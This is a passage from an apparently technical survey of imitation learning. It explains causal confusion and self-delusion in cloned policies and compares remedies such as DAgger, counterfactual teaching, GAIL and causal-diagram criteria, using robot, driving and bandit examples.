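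Removing the history altogether can hide copying, because history can improve a policy's reward while also causing it to copy. Wen and colleagues cloned policies for six simulated robots from joint positions alone, so the policies had no direct information about velocity. Adding the previous frame raised the reward in five of the six tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the reward rose from −38 to 820, but the expert scored 1,336. Further tests showed that the policies with history were copying, so a policy that improves with history still needs testing.

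A designer can instead keep the trained policy and change the history it is given. De Haan and colleagues observe that switching the brake light on or off would not change how the expert brakes, and the same intervention can be used to test the clone. For a traffic light, the designer could show the policy the same green light after a stretch of braking and after a stretch of driving. Some differences in the policy's response are legitimate, because a moving car and a stationary car need different controls. The comparison is informative when the expert would act the same way after both histories.

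To measure repetition, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next action from only the previous nine actions, once on the expert's trajectories and once on the clone's. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. The prediction error for the clone's actions was about a third of that for the expert's in HalfCheetah and about a fortieth in Humanoid. Across tasks, the more predictable the clone was relative to the expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it earned. In one sequence of images, a simulated walker falls because its right knee stays extended when it should bend. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

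High predictability does not prove copying. A clone may smooth out random variation in the expert's actions, and a robot that has fallen over may simply lie still. It is a reason to look at the moments when the expert changed action, where copying and responding come apart. If the expert changes action in a fraction s of frames, the overall error is

error = (1 − s) × error where the action stays the same + s × error where it changes.

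With s = 0.01, a policy that misses every change and gets everything else right is 99% accurate overall but 0% accurate on the changes. Measuring accuracy on the changes requires only recordings, but the designer should allow a few frames either way, since braking slightly early is not a failure to brake. With a simulator, the designer can also start the policy just before a change and time its response.

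For driving, a simple closed-loop measure is how often the car stalls. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, counted a task as an inertia failure if the car was nearly stationary for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. Two existing imitation planners failed this way in 40% and 42% of 100 tasks in the town where the training data was collected.

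Stall rates have to be read together with collision rates. A comparison policy that always drove at constant speed never stalled but crashed in 71% of tasks. One variant of Samsami and colleagues' method crashed in only 4%, largely because it stalled in 77%.

### The same past with a different goal

In ordinary traffic, a car's recent path is a good guide to where it will go next, so a policy that copies its past motion can score well on a test set of ordinary drives. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to weaken the link between past and future paths. They began with 3,888 scenes recorded by real cars in the Waymo Open Dataset, each with one second of history and a goal taken from the route the car drove. They then searched the lane map for other places the car could have reached by turning, changing lane or going straight. They chose new goals as far from the start as the original one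 and discarded near-duplicates. The expanded set has about 9,096 scenes, in which the same history can precede different goals.

MTR is a network trained to predict how recorded cars will move. It proposes six possible trajectories, and the simulated car normally follows the most probable one, with regular updates. A drive counts as complete if the car comes within 2 meters of the goal. MTR completed 51.0% of drives on the original set and 20.6% on the larger one. Collisions and departures from the road hardly changed. In most of the additional failures, the car neither crashed nor reached the goal.

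Much of this drop may occur because MTR does not receive the goal, rather than because of copying. It drives in much the same way for every goal attached to a scene, so it can reach only one of them. If the larger set includes the original goals, and MTR completes 51.0% of those and none of the new ones, its completion rate would be 0.510 × 3,888 / 9,096, or 21.8%, which is close to the reported figure. A planner that perceived the road perfectly but did not receive the goal would show a similar drop.

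Zhou and colleagues recognized that the comparison was unfair to MTR, so they also let the car follow whichever of the six trajectories ended nearest the goal. The car then completed 30.8% of the drives, a more informative result. Even so, the score could be low because MTR rarely proposes unusual routes or because the new routes are harder to drive. No human driver attempted the new goals, so the highest achievable score is unknown. A planner that combined imitation with reinforcement learning and did receive the goal completed 49.6% of the drives, so at least about half of the goals are reachable, though this planner left the road in 26.8% of drives.

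The design suits planners that take a goal as input, because the tester can keep the past fixed, change the goal and see whether the driving changes. "Open-loop" can mean different things, which matters when comparing results. Zhou and colleagues use it for carrying out a single prediction to the end without revising it, rather than for measuring prediction error on held-out demonstrations.

### Is causal confusion just distribution shift?

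Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation and attribute the failures to covariate shift, a change between training and use in how often each input occurs. They argue that copying is a severe case of this shift because past actions feed back into the policy's input. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the term "covariate shift" for drift.

De Haan and colleagues named the previous state and action as the confounder. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner can observe both, so nothing is confounded in the strict sense. Behavior cloning recovers the expert's policy if the model can represent it and the data are unlimited and cover every situation. On this view, the failures come from too little data or too limited a model.

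Their bound fits the traffic-light example well. Let T be the number of steps, ε the policy's error rate on the expert's states, and C the largest ratio, over all states, of the policy's visit frequency to the expert's. If each disagreement with the expert adds a loss of 1, the policy's total extra loss is at most the smaller of TCε and T²ε. In the 100-frame example, the state "green light, previous action brake" occurs once in the recording. The copying policy enters it at frame 51 and stays for 50 frames, so C = 50. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound TCε is 100 × 50 × 0.01 = 50, equal to the number of frames in which the copying policy fails to accelerate.

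Spencer and colleagues also repeated some of the cloning experiments with stronger optimization and different models. In MountainCar, where scores closer to zero are better, the clone scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, while the expert scored −99.6. This casts doubt on the original MountainCar finding. But they didn't report runs with the previous action for Hopper or the Atari games, so the Pong result stands, as does the driving comparison. In two of their own tasks, Ant and Walker2d, the average score fell when they added the previous action, although the results varied widely.

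The two camps agree on more than the dispute suggests, since De Haan and colleagues themselves describe causal confusion as an effect of distribution shift. The causal account adds guidance on which input to suspect, namely one that predicts the expert's action but whose alteration would not change that action. The shift account explains why more data can help, provided they are varied. Another thousand recordings of the same junction add only a thousand frames in which the light is green and the brake is still on. Codevilla and colleagues warn that performance can even fall as a driving dataset grows, if common behavior accumulates faster than rare reactions.

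With a hidden context, data of this kind no longer help. Spencer and colleagues accept that an unobserved confounder would cause poor performance even with infinite data, but they still describe the result as covariate shift and propose to measure and adjust for it. That description is incomplete, because covariate shift changes only how often each input occurs, while a hidden context also changes the right answer for a given input.

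In the five-armed bandit, after arm 3 is pulled once without reward, the probability that the expert pulls it next is 27% if the expert made the first pull, but 14% if an uninformed agent did. A sufficiently flexible model trained on recordings of the expert learns the 27% figure, and giving that history more weight in training does not change this. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem persists even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of actions and observations, because the hidden context influenced how often each sequence occurred.

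Whether context is hidden from the learner also affects how much it benefits from an expert on call to label the situations it reaches. Ortega and colleagues note that when nothing is hidden, these labels become less valuable as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but when context is hidden, they remain necessary however good the predictions are.

Self-delusion and causal confusion can produce the same behavior. The bandit agent that pulled arm 3 nineteen times in twenty would fail a repetition test just as a copying car would. A designer who suspects that a particular fact hidden from the policy is causing the repetition can train another version that sees it. If the repetition disappears, the hidden fact was probably the cause. If it continues even when the policy sees everything the expert saw, causal confusion is the likelier explanation, and the designer should look for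 recordings that include more moments when the expert changed action.

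## Removing the error when an expert or a simulator is available

Self-delusion arises because someone who knew the hidden context chose the actions in the training histories. On-policy imitation removes this cause by having the learner choose those actions instead. It is possible when the designer can let the learner act during training and ask the expert what it would have done in the same situations. The method also reduces drift and causal confusion, because the learner trains on the situations that its own actions lead to.

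### Why the learner's own histories give the right inference

A learner that cannot see the context θ chooses its actions from its history alone. In data that the learner produced, the factor π_E(aᵢ | θ, hᵢ) in the conditional formula therefore becomes π(aᵢ | hᵢ), the learner's own probability for the action. This probability is the same for every θ, so it cancels and leaves the interventional formula. Ordinary supervised learning on these histories thus leads to the interventional policy, and the network needs no special machinery for causal reasoning.

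Counting episodes in the five-armed bandit shows how this happens. Suppose a blind learner begins 6,500 training episodes by pulling arm 3. Each arm is the best one in about 1,300 of them. The pull fails in 325 of the episodes where arm 3 is best and in 3,900 of the rest. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time, so the expert would pull arm 3 next in 0.6 × 325 + 0.1 × 3,900 = 585 of the 4,225 failed episodes, or 14%. A network fitted to the expert's answers learns this correct figure. In recordings of the expert acting alone, a failed first pull of arm 3 is followed by another pull of arm 3 27% of the time.

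The same reasoning applies to any policy that does not observe the context, even a poor one, so trajectories from earlier versions of the learner remain usable.

### DAgger and counterfactual teaching

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced the best-known on-policy method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works as follows:

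1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

The learner's action takes effect, and the expert's answer is only a training target. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested the method on steering in a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. To use the method against self-delusion, the designer must give the policy its history and make sure the expert knows the context when answering.

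The original demonstrations stay in the data, and their histories still contain informed actions. If half of the bandit episodes come from the expert and half from a blind learner, the fitted probability of pulling arm 3 again after one failure is 19%, between the correct 14% and the deluded 27%. The learner's share of the data grows with every round, and a designer can speed up the correction by giving newer data more weight.

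Ortega and colleagues arrived at nearly the same procedure from the theory of interventions and named it counterfactual teaching. Each training episode runs as follows:

1. Draw a context at random and show it to the expert but not to the agent.
2. Have the agent compute a probability for each action from its memory of the episode.
3. Sample an action from those probabilities, carry it out, and store it in the agent's memory.
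4. Ask the expert for the action ā it would have taken, and charge the agent a loss of −log P(ā). Then discard ā, so that it never enters the history.
5. Let the environment respond, charge the agent −log of the probability it gave to that response, and return to step 2.

The name refers to step 4, where the loss depends on an action that nobody carried out.

Step 3 also needs a "stop-gradient". Training adjusts each weight in the network according to its calculated contribution to a loss. A stop-gradient makes this calculation treat the sampled action as a fixed input, so each loss changes only the prediction for the history that actually occurred. Otherwise, a loss late in the episode could also change the probabilities of earlier actions, for example by favoring actions that make the expert easy to predict afterward.

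Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible agent trained this way ends up with

P(aₜ | past actions, past observations) = Q(aₜ | do(past actions), past observations),

where P is the agent's prediction and Q stands for the true probabilities of the expert and the task. The main step in the proof is the cancellation described above: the agent's probabilities for its own actions do not depend on θ, so they move outside the sum over contexts.

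DAgger and counterfactual teaching both train on histories that the learner produced, each paired with the action the expert would take next. Swamy and colleagues point out that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to Forward, a forerunner of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each time step. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell wanted to prevent drift and did not consider hidden variables, whereas Ortega and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from treating its own actions as evidence.

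### Averaging mistakes or adding them up

Swamy and colleagues compared what the two kinds of training can guarantee in very long episodes. Let the gap be the average reward per step that the learner loses relative to the expert. Let ε_on(t) be the learner's error at step t on histories it produced itself, and ε_off(t) its error at step t on the expert's histories. The recovery constant H limits how much reward a single mistake can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. As the episode length T grows without limit,

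on-policy: gap ≤ H × ε_on(∞)

off-policy: gap ≤ ε_off(1) + ε_off(2) + ε_off(3) + …

Here ε_on(∞) is the value the on-policy error settles at. The full off-policy bound also includes a term at each step for what cannot yet be inferred about the context from the history.

The difference comes from how much reward one mistake can lose. In the on-policy case, each mistake reduces the reward by at most about H, so when the total is divided by T, the contribution of the early mistakes shrinks to zero as T grows. A learner may therefore guess badly at first and still match the expert on average, provided it learns from the results. In the off-policy case, nothing in the data limits the loss, so one mistake could lose reward at every remaining step, up to T of them. This cancels the division by T and leaves the plain sum.

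Swamy and colleagues use a walk along a cliff to show that the off-policy bound cannot be improved in general. At step t the learner steps off with probability 1/(t + 1), and then earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Its error rate falls toward zero, but so does its chance of still being on the cliff, which after T steps is ½ × ⅔ × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1). After 99 steps, the error rate and the chance of survival are both 1%.

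The cliff problem has no hidden context, so it isn't evidence about self-delusion in particular. Even with an expert available, a learner that had already fallen could not recover, because H in that problem is as large as the episode length. The on-policy guarantee is useful only when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the history eventually reveals what the expert knew. The bandit satisfies both conditions as long as its feedback carries some information.

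### Does history help or hurt?

Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks to control two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed, drawn at random for each episode. The expert knew the target speed. For HalfCheetah, the learner received only a signal showing whether it was above or below the target. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the learner received no information about the target until step 200. Each method had one version that saw only the current state and another that also saw the last five states and four actions.

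Adding this short history lowered the average reward of the cloned policies on both robots. Policies trained with DAgger showed no such sharp drop, and with enough training, the DAgger policy with history predicted the expert's actions on its own trajectories better than the one without. These results are averages over four runs.

Both methods used about the same amount of computation but different amounts of data. Cloning used 25 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps. On HalfCheetah, DAgger used the same 25 and then collected expert labels on 180 of its own trajectories. Some of DAgger's advantage may come from having more labels.

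A later experiment controlled for the number of labels. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, trained a robot to push objects aside until it could grasp a target, while its own arm blocked the camera. The teacher, a program, knew where every object was. The student had a memory and received its previous action as an input. With 26,373 labels each, a student trained on the teacher's runs succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes, and one trained on labelled student runs succeeded in 87.8%. So it matters which runs are labelled. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from curing self-delusion, since labels on the student's own runs also reduce drift.

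### When one attempt takes many steps

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points out that labeling single steps can also make a policy worse. For example, a learner might start in the middle of a corridor with a goal 10 steps away, either to the left or to the right, and learn nothing about which until it reaches an end. At every position, half of the expert's labels are "left" and half are "right", so DAgger learns to choose a direction at random at each step and takes 100 steps on average to reach either end. A plain clone treats its first step as if the expert had taken it, so it keeps going in that direction and reaches an end in 10 steps.

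In this case the clone's false belief helps, because it makes the clone finish what it started. Poddar and colleagues report that this is why DAgger did worse than plain cloning in their robot experiments. The bandit does not have this problem because a single pull is a complete attempt.

One solution, ASTEROID, uses expert labels for whole episodes instead of single steps. The learner first acts for one or more complete episodes in a fixed context. The expert, which knows the context, then performs an episode. The learner trains to reproduce the expert's episode, given its own earlier episodes.

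Poddar and colleagues explain the effect with three doors, one of which is correct. On its first attempt, the learner picks a door at random and succeeds one time in three. After the learner fails at door A, the expert's episodes lead to B or C equally often, so the learner tries one of those and succeeds half the time. If that fails too, every expert episode leads to the remaining door. The learner therefore learns to search systematically from an expert that never explores.

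Here the learner treats its finished episodes as interventions, but during an episode it still treats its own actions as the expert's, which keeps its behavior consistent. The result approximates posterior sampling. This works like Ortega and Braun's Bayesian control rule, except that the agent keeps each context it draws for a whole episode. Poddar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the learner's shortfall relative to exact posterior sampling grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For a learner trained on a fixed set of histories, the shortfall can grow with the square of that number.

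### How far the costs have fallen

When the expert is a program running in a simulator, labels are now easy to get. Poddar and colleagues taught a robot arm to find and lift a cube by touch with about 24,000 expert episodes, and to insert a peg using only a wrist camera with about 16,000. The reinforcement learning methods they compared with ASTEROID used around 100 million simulation steps, roughly a hundred times as many. The experts took about eight hours to train, because learning is much easier with access to the simulator's full state. Reinforcement learning from the wrist camera alone ran for about four days and reached 10% success.

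Poddar and colleagues then moved a policy from simulation to a real robot arm, which had to find a cube with its cameras off. They report a 40% improvement in success over a clone, but they tested each policy only ten times.

Song and colleagues compared DAgger with reinforcement learning on three simulated bodies controlled from images. With no motor noise, DAgger achieved the highest reward on all three and reached it sooner, even counting the time to train the expert. As motor noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger. A designer with a good simulator should therefore try DAgger first in a predictable environment and plan for reinforcement learning in an unpredictable one.

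A human expert's time is limited, so in most recent robot work the person watches the robot and takes over when it struggles, rather than labeling every step. *Recova* (2026) reports that such corrections raised a robot's average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. In a later session, four robots worked at once for 14 minutes, and people controlled them for 11% of the combined time, or about six minutes.

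*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) compares corrections with additional demonstrations for folding clothes. Increasing the demonstrations from 30 to 120 hours raised success from 34% to 84%. Separately, three rounds of corrections raised a policy's success from 58% to 93%. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), each round of corrections consisted of only 1 to 1.5 hours of robot data. In the first round, about 30% of that data came from human intervention.

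Other methods reduce the expert's work by requesting help less often or by making help easier to give. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests help only when a situation looks unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. With *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), a person can correct a moving robot by gently pushing it, without stopping it. The method improved success by more than 50% on flipping a book and on fitting a belt, using few corrections.

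These robot studies measured success and did not test for self-delusion, so the gains may come mostly from reducing drift. Takeovers also bring back part of the original problem, because the person's actions enter the history. If the person knows something the policy cannot observe, a policy with memory can learn from those steps to treat actions as evidence.

A simple precaution is to label each action with who chose it and give that label to the network. When the policy later acts alone, every action is labeled "learner", so the network can interpret it as the learner's own choice. This follows Ortega and colleagues' recommendation to treat an action and its intervened version as two different symbols.

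Corrections can also introduce new misleading clues. *Scalable Behavior Cloning* recorded its demonstrations with the robot in a cage and its corrections without one. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, because it could exploit this difference.

### A simulator but no expert to ask

If the expert is no longer available but the learner can still practice, the learner can try to produce behavior that resembles the expert's over whole episodes. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes two families of methods that do this.

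Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's. The learner is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for behavior that the second network classifies as the expert's. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behavior, then trains a policy to maximize it.

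Both can work against self-delusion because they evaluate the learner by what happens when it acts. A bandit agent that stays on a wrong arm collects far fewer rewards than the expert, so its episodes are easy to tell apart from the expert's. The comparison has to cover observations as well as actions, since the expert also pulls one arm repeatedly.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that the gap under this approach is at most the long-run mismatch between the learner's and the expert's behavior, with no recovery constant. This bound requires the learner to act in the environment. In Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's list, six of the seven adversarial methods do so, but four of the five inverse reinforcement learning methods use fixed data, so the bound does not cover those four.

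GAIL can avoid the error, but it needs a lot of practice. De Haan and colleagues trained it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with and without the previous action as an input. The two learning curves did not differ significantly, so the extra input caused no causal confusion. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to match what one of their own methods achieved in tens, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

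### Finding the misleading input by experiment

De Haan and colleagues designed a method for causal confusion that searches for the subset of inputs that actually influence the expert. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, far too many to train a separate network for each.

They therefore train a single network for all of them. For each training example, they draw a random mask G, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and sets the rest to zero. The network receives the masked inputs and the mask, and learns to predict the expert's action. After training, each mask defines a policy.

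The program then searches for the best mask, using either rewards or an expert. With rewards, it picks a mask, runs the corresponding policy for one episode, and records the total reward. It then fits a linear formula that gives each input a weight based on whether episodes went better with or without it. New masks favor inputs with high weights, and the process repeats. For Hopper's 14 inputs, the program estimates 14 weights instead of testing each of the 16,384 possible masks.

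With an expert, the program collects situations and asks the expert what to do in those where the actions chosen under different masks differ most. It then favors the masks that lead to the expert's actions. This limits the number of questions by skipping situations where every mask leads to the same action, since these can't help choose between masks.

After tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, the reward version had found the true causes and performed nearly as well as a policy that had never received the misleading input. The expert version also identified the causes on both tasks, and it earned more reward than DAgger with the same number of questions to the expert. DAgger needed hundreds of questions on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to do as well. The Hopper result is more informative because Spencer and colleagues could not reproduce the original MountainCar finding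 with stronger optimization.

For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers and treated these as the inputs. Searching by reward improved the policy in all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policy did as well as one trained on similarly compressed images without the misleading symbol. Asking the expert did not work on these games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward. This is plausible, since a policy can agree with the expert at almost every moment and still miss the ball.

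The method also assumes that each input represents one thing. To test this, de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a fixed rotation, so that each one contained some of the true causes and some of the previous action. Mixing lowered the score from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes of searching by reward, and from −140 to −165 after 20 questions to the expert.

Correcting self-delusion requires changing what the agent infers from its past actions. Removing those actions from its input does not work, because an agent that cannot see its past actions cannot interpret their results.

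### What an informed expert cannot teach

An expert who already knows the context never needs to look for information, so the learner cannot learn to do so from its labels. In the forest with a teddy bear or a grizzly, an informed expert hugs the teddy and runs from the grizzly without stopping to look. A learner that cannot yet tell which bear it faces receives the label "hug" half the time and "run" half the time, so it learns to do each with probability ½. Although the learner has no false belief about the bear, this policy earns only 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 on average, half as much as always hugging and a quarter as much as looking first.

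Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that ASTEROID has the same limit, since it can search only among actions that the expert sometimes takes. It learns to try door B because the expert goes there when B is correct, but it would not learn to read a sign that the expert always ignores. In such cases the designer needs reinforcement learning, or demonstrations from someone who also lacked the information.

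Some contexts stay hidden whatever the agent does. If a bandit's feedback is wrong exactly half the time, or the game ends after a single box, no training method can help the agent do better than guessing. In these cases, on-policy training only stops the agent from becoming confident in its guess.

A simulator also has to contain the contexts the policy will encounter later. Poddar and colleagues trained a policy to find goals at a distance of 0.7 from its starting point and then moved the goals outward. On a scale where 1 is best, the policy scored 0.98 at a distance of 0.75 but 0.41 at a distance of 1.

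Finally, a half-trained policy has to act, and its mistakes can be dangerous. Poddar and colleagues warn that a policy trained by their method may explore unsafely even though its expert never did, and they suggest explicit safety constraints. De Haan and colleagues note that in road driving it may be impossible to put a human expert into the dangerous situations a half-trained policy would create.

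## What can be done with recordings alone

Often the expert is no longer available and a half-trained policy cannot practice safely, so the designer has only recordings. Ortega and colleagues left this case open in 2021. Researchers have since found strict conditions under which recordings are enough, but some methods that never query the expert still require interaction with the environment.

### Splicing recordings together

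Counterfactual teaching requires the learner's own action to take effect. Suppose a designer tries this with a recording of the five-armed bandit in which the expert pulled arm 1, but the learner samples arm 3. The recording contains the expert's choice, which is enough to score the learner's prediction, but not the payout that arm 3 would have given, so the episode cannot continue.

Switching to another recording in which the expert began with arm 3 does not fix the error, because the expert is more likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm. Arm 3 is best in 60% of the recordings that begin with it, compared with 20% of all recordings. It therefore succeeds in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of the spliced episodes, whereas a blind pull of arm 3 succeeds 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35% of the time. After a failed first pull, the learner would pull arm 3 again 27% of the time instead of the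 correct 14%, just as with plain cloning.

More recordings would only make the 55% and 27% estimates more precise, so Ortega and colleagues say the problem is not sparse data. They conclude that the designer has to add assumptions about the hidden context, but they did not know how to build these into the training of a sequence model.

### What a causal diagram can settle

One possible assumption is a causal diagram, whose arrows show which variables directly influence others. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when a diagram and a set of recordings are enough to imitate an expert who makes a single decision. They call the expert's performance imitable if the diagram and recordings together determine a policy that earns the same distribution of rewards as the expert in every world that fits the diagram. The recordings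 do not have to include the reward.

Their test, the π-backdoor criterion, has two steps:

1. Delete the arrows that leave the action.
2. Look for a set of variables Z that the imitator can see before acting and that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward.

If such a set exists, the designer can clone the expert from those variables alone, using π(a | z) = P(a | z), and the clone will match the expert's performance. If no such set exists, there is at least one world that fits the diagram in which no imitator can match the expert's performance.

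Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example with car horns. A human driver can hear horns, but the recordings contain only video. Let F, B and S stand for the traffic in front, behind and to the side, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn sounds when an odd number of them are 1, the driver reacts exactly when it sounds, and the reward is 1 for reacting correctly. The diagram is

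F, B, S → horn → action

F, B, S, action → reward

With cameras on all sides, the imitator sees F, B and S. These three block every path from the action back through the horn to the reward, so the driver's performance is imitable. The imitator can work out from the video when the horn must have sounded, and it gets a reward of 1 every time, as the driver does.

Without the side camera, S is hidden and the path action ← horn ← S → reward stays open. S is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the imitator sees in front and behind, so every policy earns 0.5 on average. More recordings cannot help, because they contain nothing about S that the imitator could use when it acts.

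The criterion can also identify harmful inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with drone recordings of highway traffic, modified to fit a chosen diagram. The driver responded to the front car's tail light, which the drone could not record. A car on the left braked because of both that light and the weather, and the weather also affected the reward. Once a policy takes the left car's braking as an input, the tail light and the weather become correlated, since either could explain the braking. This opens a previously closed path from action to reward. A policy that used only the front car's velocity reproduced the expert's reward distribution almost exactly, with a total absolute difference of 0.0018, compared with 0.2937 for a policy that also used the left car's braking.

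The frequencies in the recordings sometimes make imitation possible even when the diagram alone does not. Zhang and colleagues look for a recorded variable that carries all of the action's influence on the reward, then find a policy that reproduces the distribution of that variable. In a small test that used images of handwritten digits as the variable between action and outcome, this method reduced the difference from 0.1900 to 0.0634.

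Kumor and colleagues extended the criterion to several decisions in a row, where a later action can make up for an earlier one. Suppose the expert's first action depends on a hidden fact and affects the reward only because the second action responds to it. If the imitator learns something about the hidden fact between the two decisions, it can base the second action on that information and ignore the effects of the first, so a bad first guess no longer matters. Their algorithm finds suitable inputs for every action, if any exist, in time polynomial in the size of the diagram.

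The same paper also reports results for 10,000 random worlds drawn for each of several small diagrams. For the diagram just described, the average reward from cloning differed from the expert's by 0.04% when using the chosen inputs and by 0.26% when using everything visible. The horn example is therefore a worst case, and the harm in a typical world may be slight.

By this criterion, exact imitation is impossible in the five-armed bandit. Which arm is best influences both the expert's pull and the payout, and no variable the agent can observe blocks that path before the first pull. The result is correct for the first pull, where an agent that cannot see which arm is best cannot match the expert. But the interventional policy can still catch up over a long episode, so a designer who needs only good average performance may still be able to get it.

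Somebody has to supply the diagram, which is the greater practical difficulty. Even with a correct diagram, the clone can drift. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* tested this in 2026 with simulated robots in mazes. A compass reading correlated with the expert's turns, partly because of a hidden wind, and the wind changed when the imitator took over. Methods that used every input almost never reached the goal. Cloning from inputs chosen with the diagram achieved 88.9% of the expert's success in a medium maze that took about 300 steps, 71.2% in a large maze that took about 700, and 30.8% with a humanoid that needed more than 1,000.

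Checking the whole history against the criterion is impractical in episodes this long, so the researchers checked only a sliding window of recent steps, assuming that earlier steps had no influence. They also combined the chosen inputs with two forms of inverse reinforcement learning, one of which gives a reward of 1 to the expert's recorded steps and 0 to the imitator's own. The new methods averaged 90% of the expert's success, but they need access to the environment because they learn from steps that the imitator collects itself.

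### Reading the context from long recordings

The obstacle disappears if the designer can recover the hidden context afterwards, for example by matching old driving recordings with archived weather forecasts. Vuorio and colleagues note that the interventional policy can be derived from the recordings once the context, θ, is among the recorded variables. The designer estimates how the expert acts and how the world responds in each context, then uses only the estimate of the world's responses to infer the context when the policy acts.

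They also prove that the recordings can be enough when nobody logged the context, provided that it stays fixed within each recording and that every action occurs infinitely often in every state. Each recording i then reveals its own dynamics, P̂ᵢ(s′ | s, a), which is how often action a in state s led to state s′. It also reveals its own expert policy, π̂ᵢ(a | s). The hats mark estimates made by counting. When the imitator acts, it gives each recording a weight according to how well that recording's dynamics explain what the imitator has experienced, and averages the recorded policies:

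weight of recording i ∝ Π P̂ᵢ(s′ | s, a)

π(a | history) = Σᵢ weightᵢ × π̂ᵢ(a | s)

The product runs over the imitator's own past steps. It leaves out the probability that the expert in recording i would choose the imitator's actions, so those actions do not count as evidence.

In the bandit example, this gives the right answer without querying an expert or running a simulator. In a fifth of the recordings, arm 3 fails 25% of the time and the expert pulls it 60% of the time. In the rest, arm 3 fails 75% of the time and the expert pulls it 10% of the time. After the imitator's first pull of arm 3 fails, the two groups have weights of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The probability of pulling arm 3 again is therefore (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 0.1) / 0.65 = 14%.

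Splicing failed because it grouped recordings by their first action alone. Here we can use the whole recording to identify its context because we assume the context never changes.

The requirement that every action recurs is much harder to meet. If an expert always pulls the best arm, each recording shows only that arm and gives no information about the other four arms' payouts in the same context. Yet a reliable expert is the most likely to cause self-delusion. Even the 60% expert pulls each wrong arm only about ten times in 100 steps, so an estimate of that arm's payout from one recording has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. In a driving task, most combinations of state and action never occur twice.

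Vuorio and colleagues therefore suggest fitting one model to all the recordings, with a learned variable standing for the context, rather than counting within each recording. They outline a fully offline algorithm for this. One network takes complete expert recordings and infers a context that explains both the expert's actions and the world's responses. The learned model of the world then generates artificial episodes in which the actions do not depend on the context. A separate network learns from these episodes to infer the context, and its inferences guide the policy when it is used. Vuorio and colleagues warn that this is a harder learning problem, and their main experiments instead use an algorithm that explores the real environment.

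### Letting the imitator explore

The tested algorithm does not need a reward or an expert to question, but it does need environment access during training. It works as follows:

1. The imitator acts in the environment, with a new hidden context in each episode.
2. An inference network learns to summarize the episode so far in a way that helps predict the next state.
3. The same network reads the expert's recordings and attaches an inferred context to each.
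4. The policy learns by ordinary cloning to predict the expert's action from the current state and the inferred context.

The inference network never learns to treat actions as evidence about the context, because the imitator chose the actions in step 1 without access to the context. In use, the agent alternates between updating its estimate of the context and acting on that estimate.

On the five-armed bandit, the trained agent closely matched the exact interventional policy. Vuorio and colleagues then tested the algorithm on three simulated control tasks. In LunarLander, the controls for the left and right engines were sometimes swapped, and only the expert knew when. The other two tasks used the noisy versions of the two-legged robot with a hidden target speed and the four-legged robot with a hidden goal. The algorithm clearly outperformed plain cloning on all three. It matched DAgger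 on two tasks and came close on the four-legged robot, where a wrong start is hard to correct without an expert's help.

The researchers also tested GAIL, which did better than cloning but worse than the new algorithm on LunarLander. On the two running robots it did worse than cloning, even with four times as much data per training step as the other methods. It also failed on the bandit, where the expert chooses partly at random but a deterministic policy can always maximize the reward that GAIL constructs.

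These comparisons used five or six training runs per method on the control tasks and an unlimited supply of fresh expert recordings. They show that the algorithm can remove the confounding, but not how it would perform with a few hundred demonstrations. The algorithm also doesn't address drift. Vuorio and colleagues add that a fixed context may be unrealistic for driving, where conditions can change from one stretch of road to the next.

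The 2026 thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* also classifies this work among methods that need an interactive expert or simulator, so a designer who has only recordings cannot use it.

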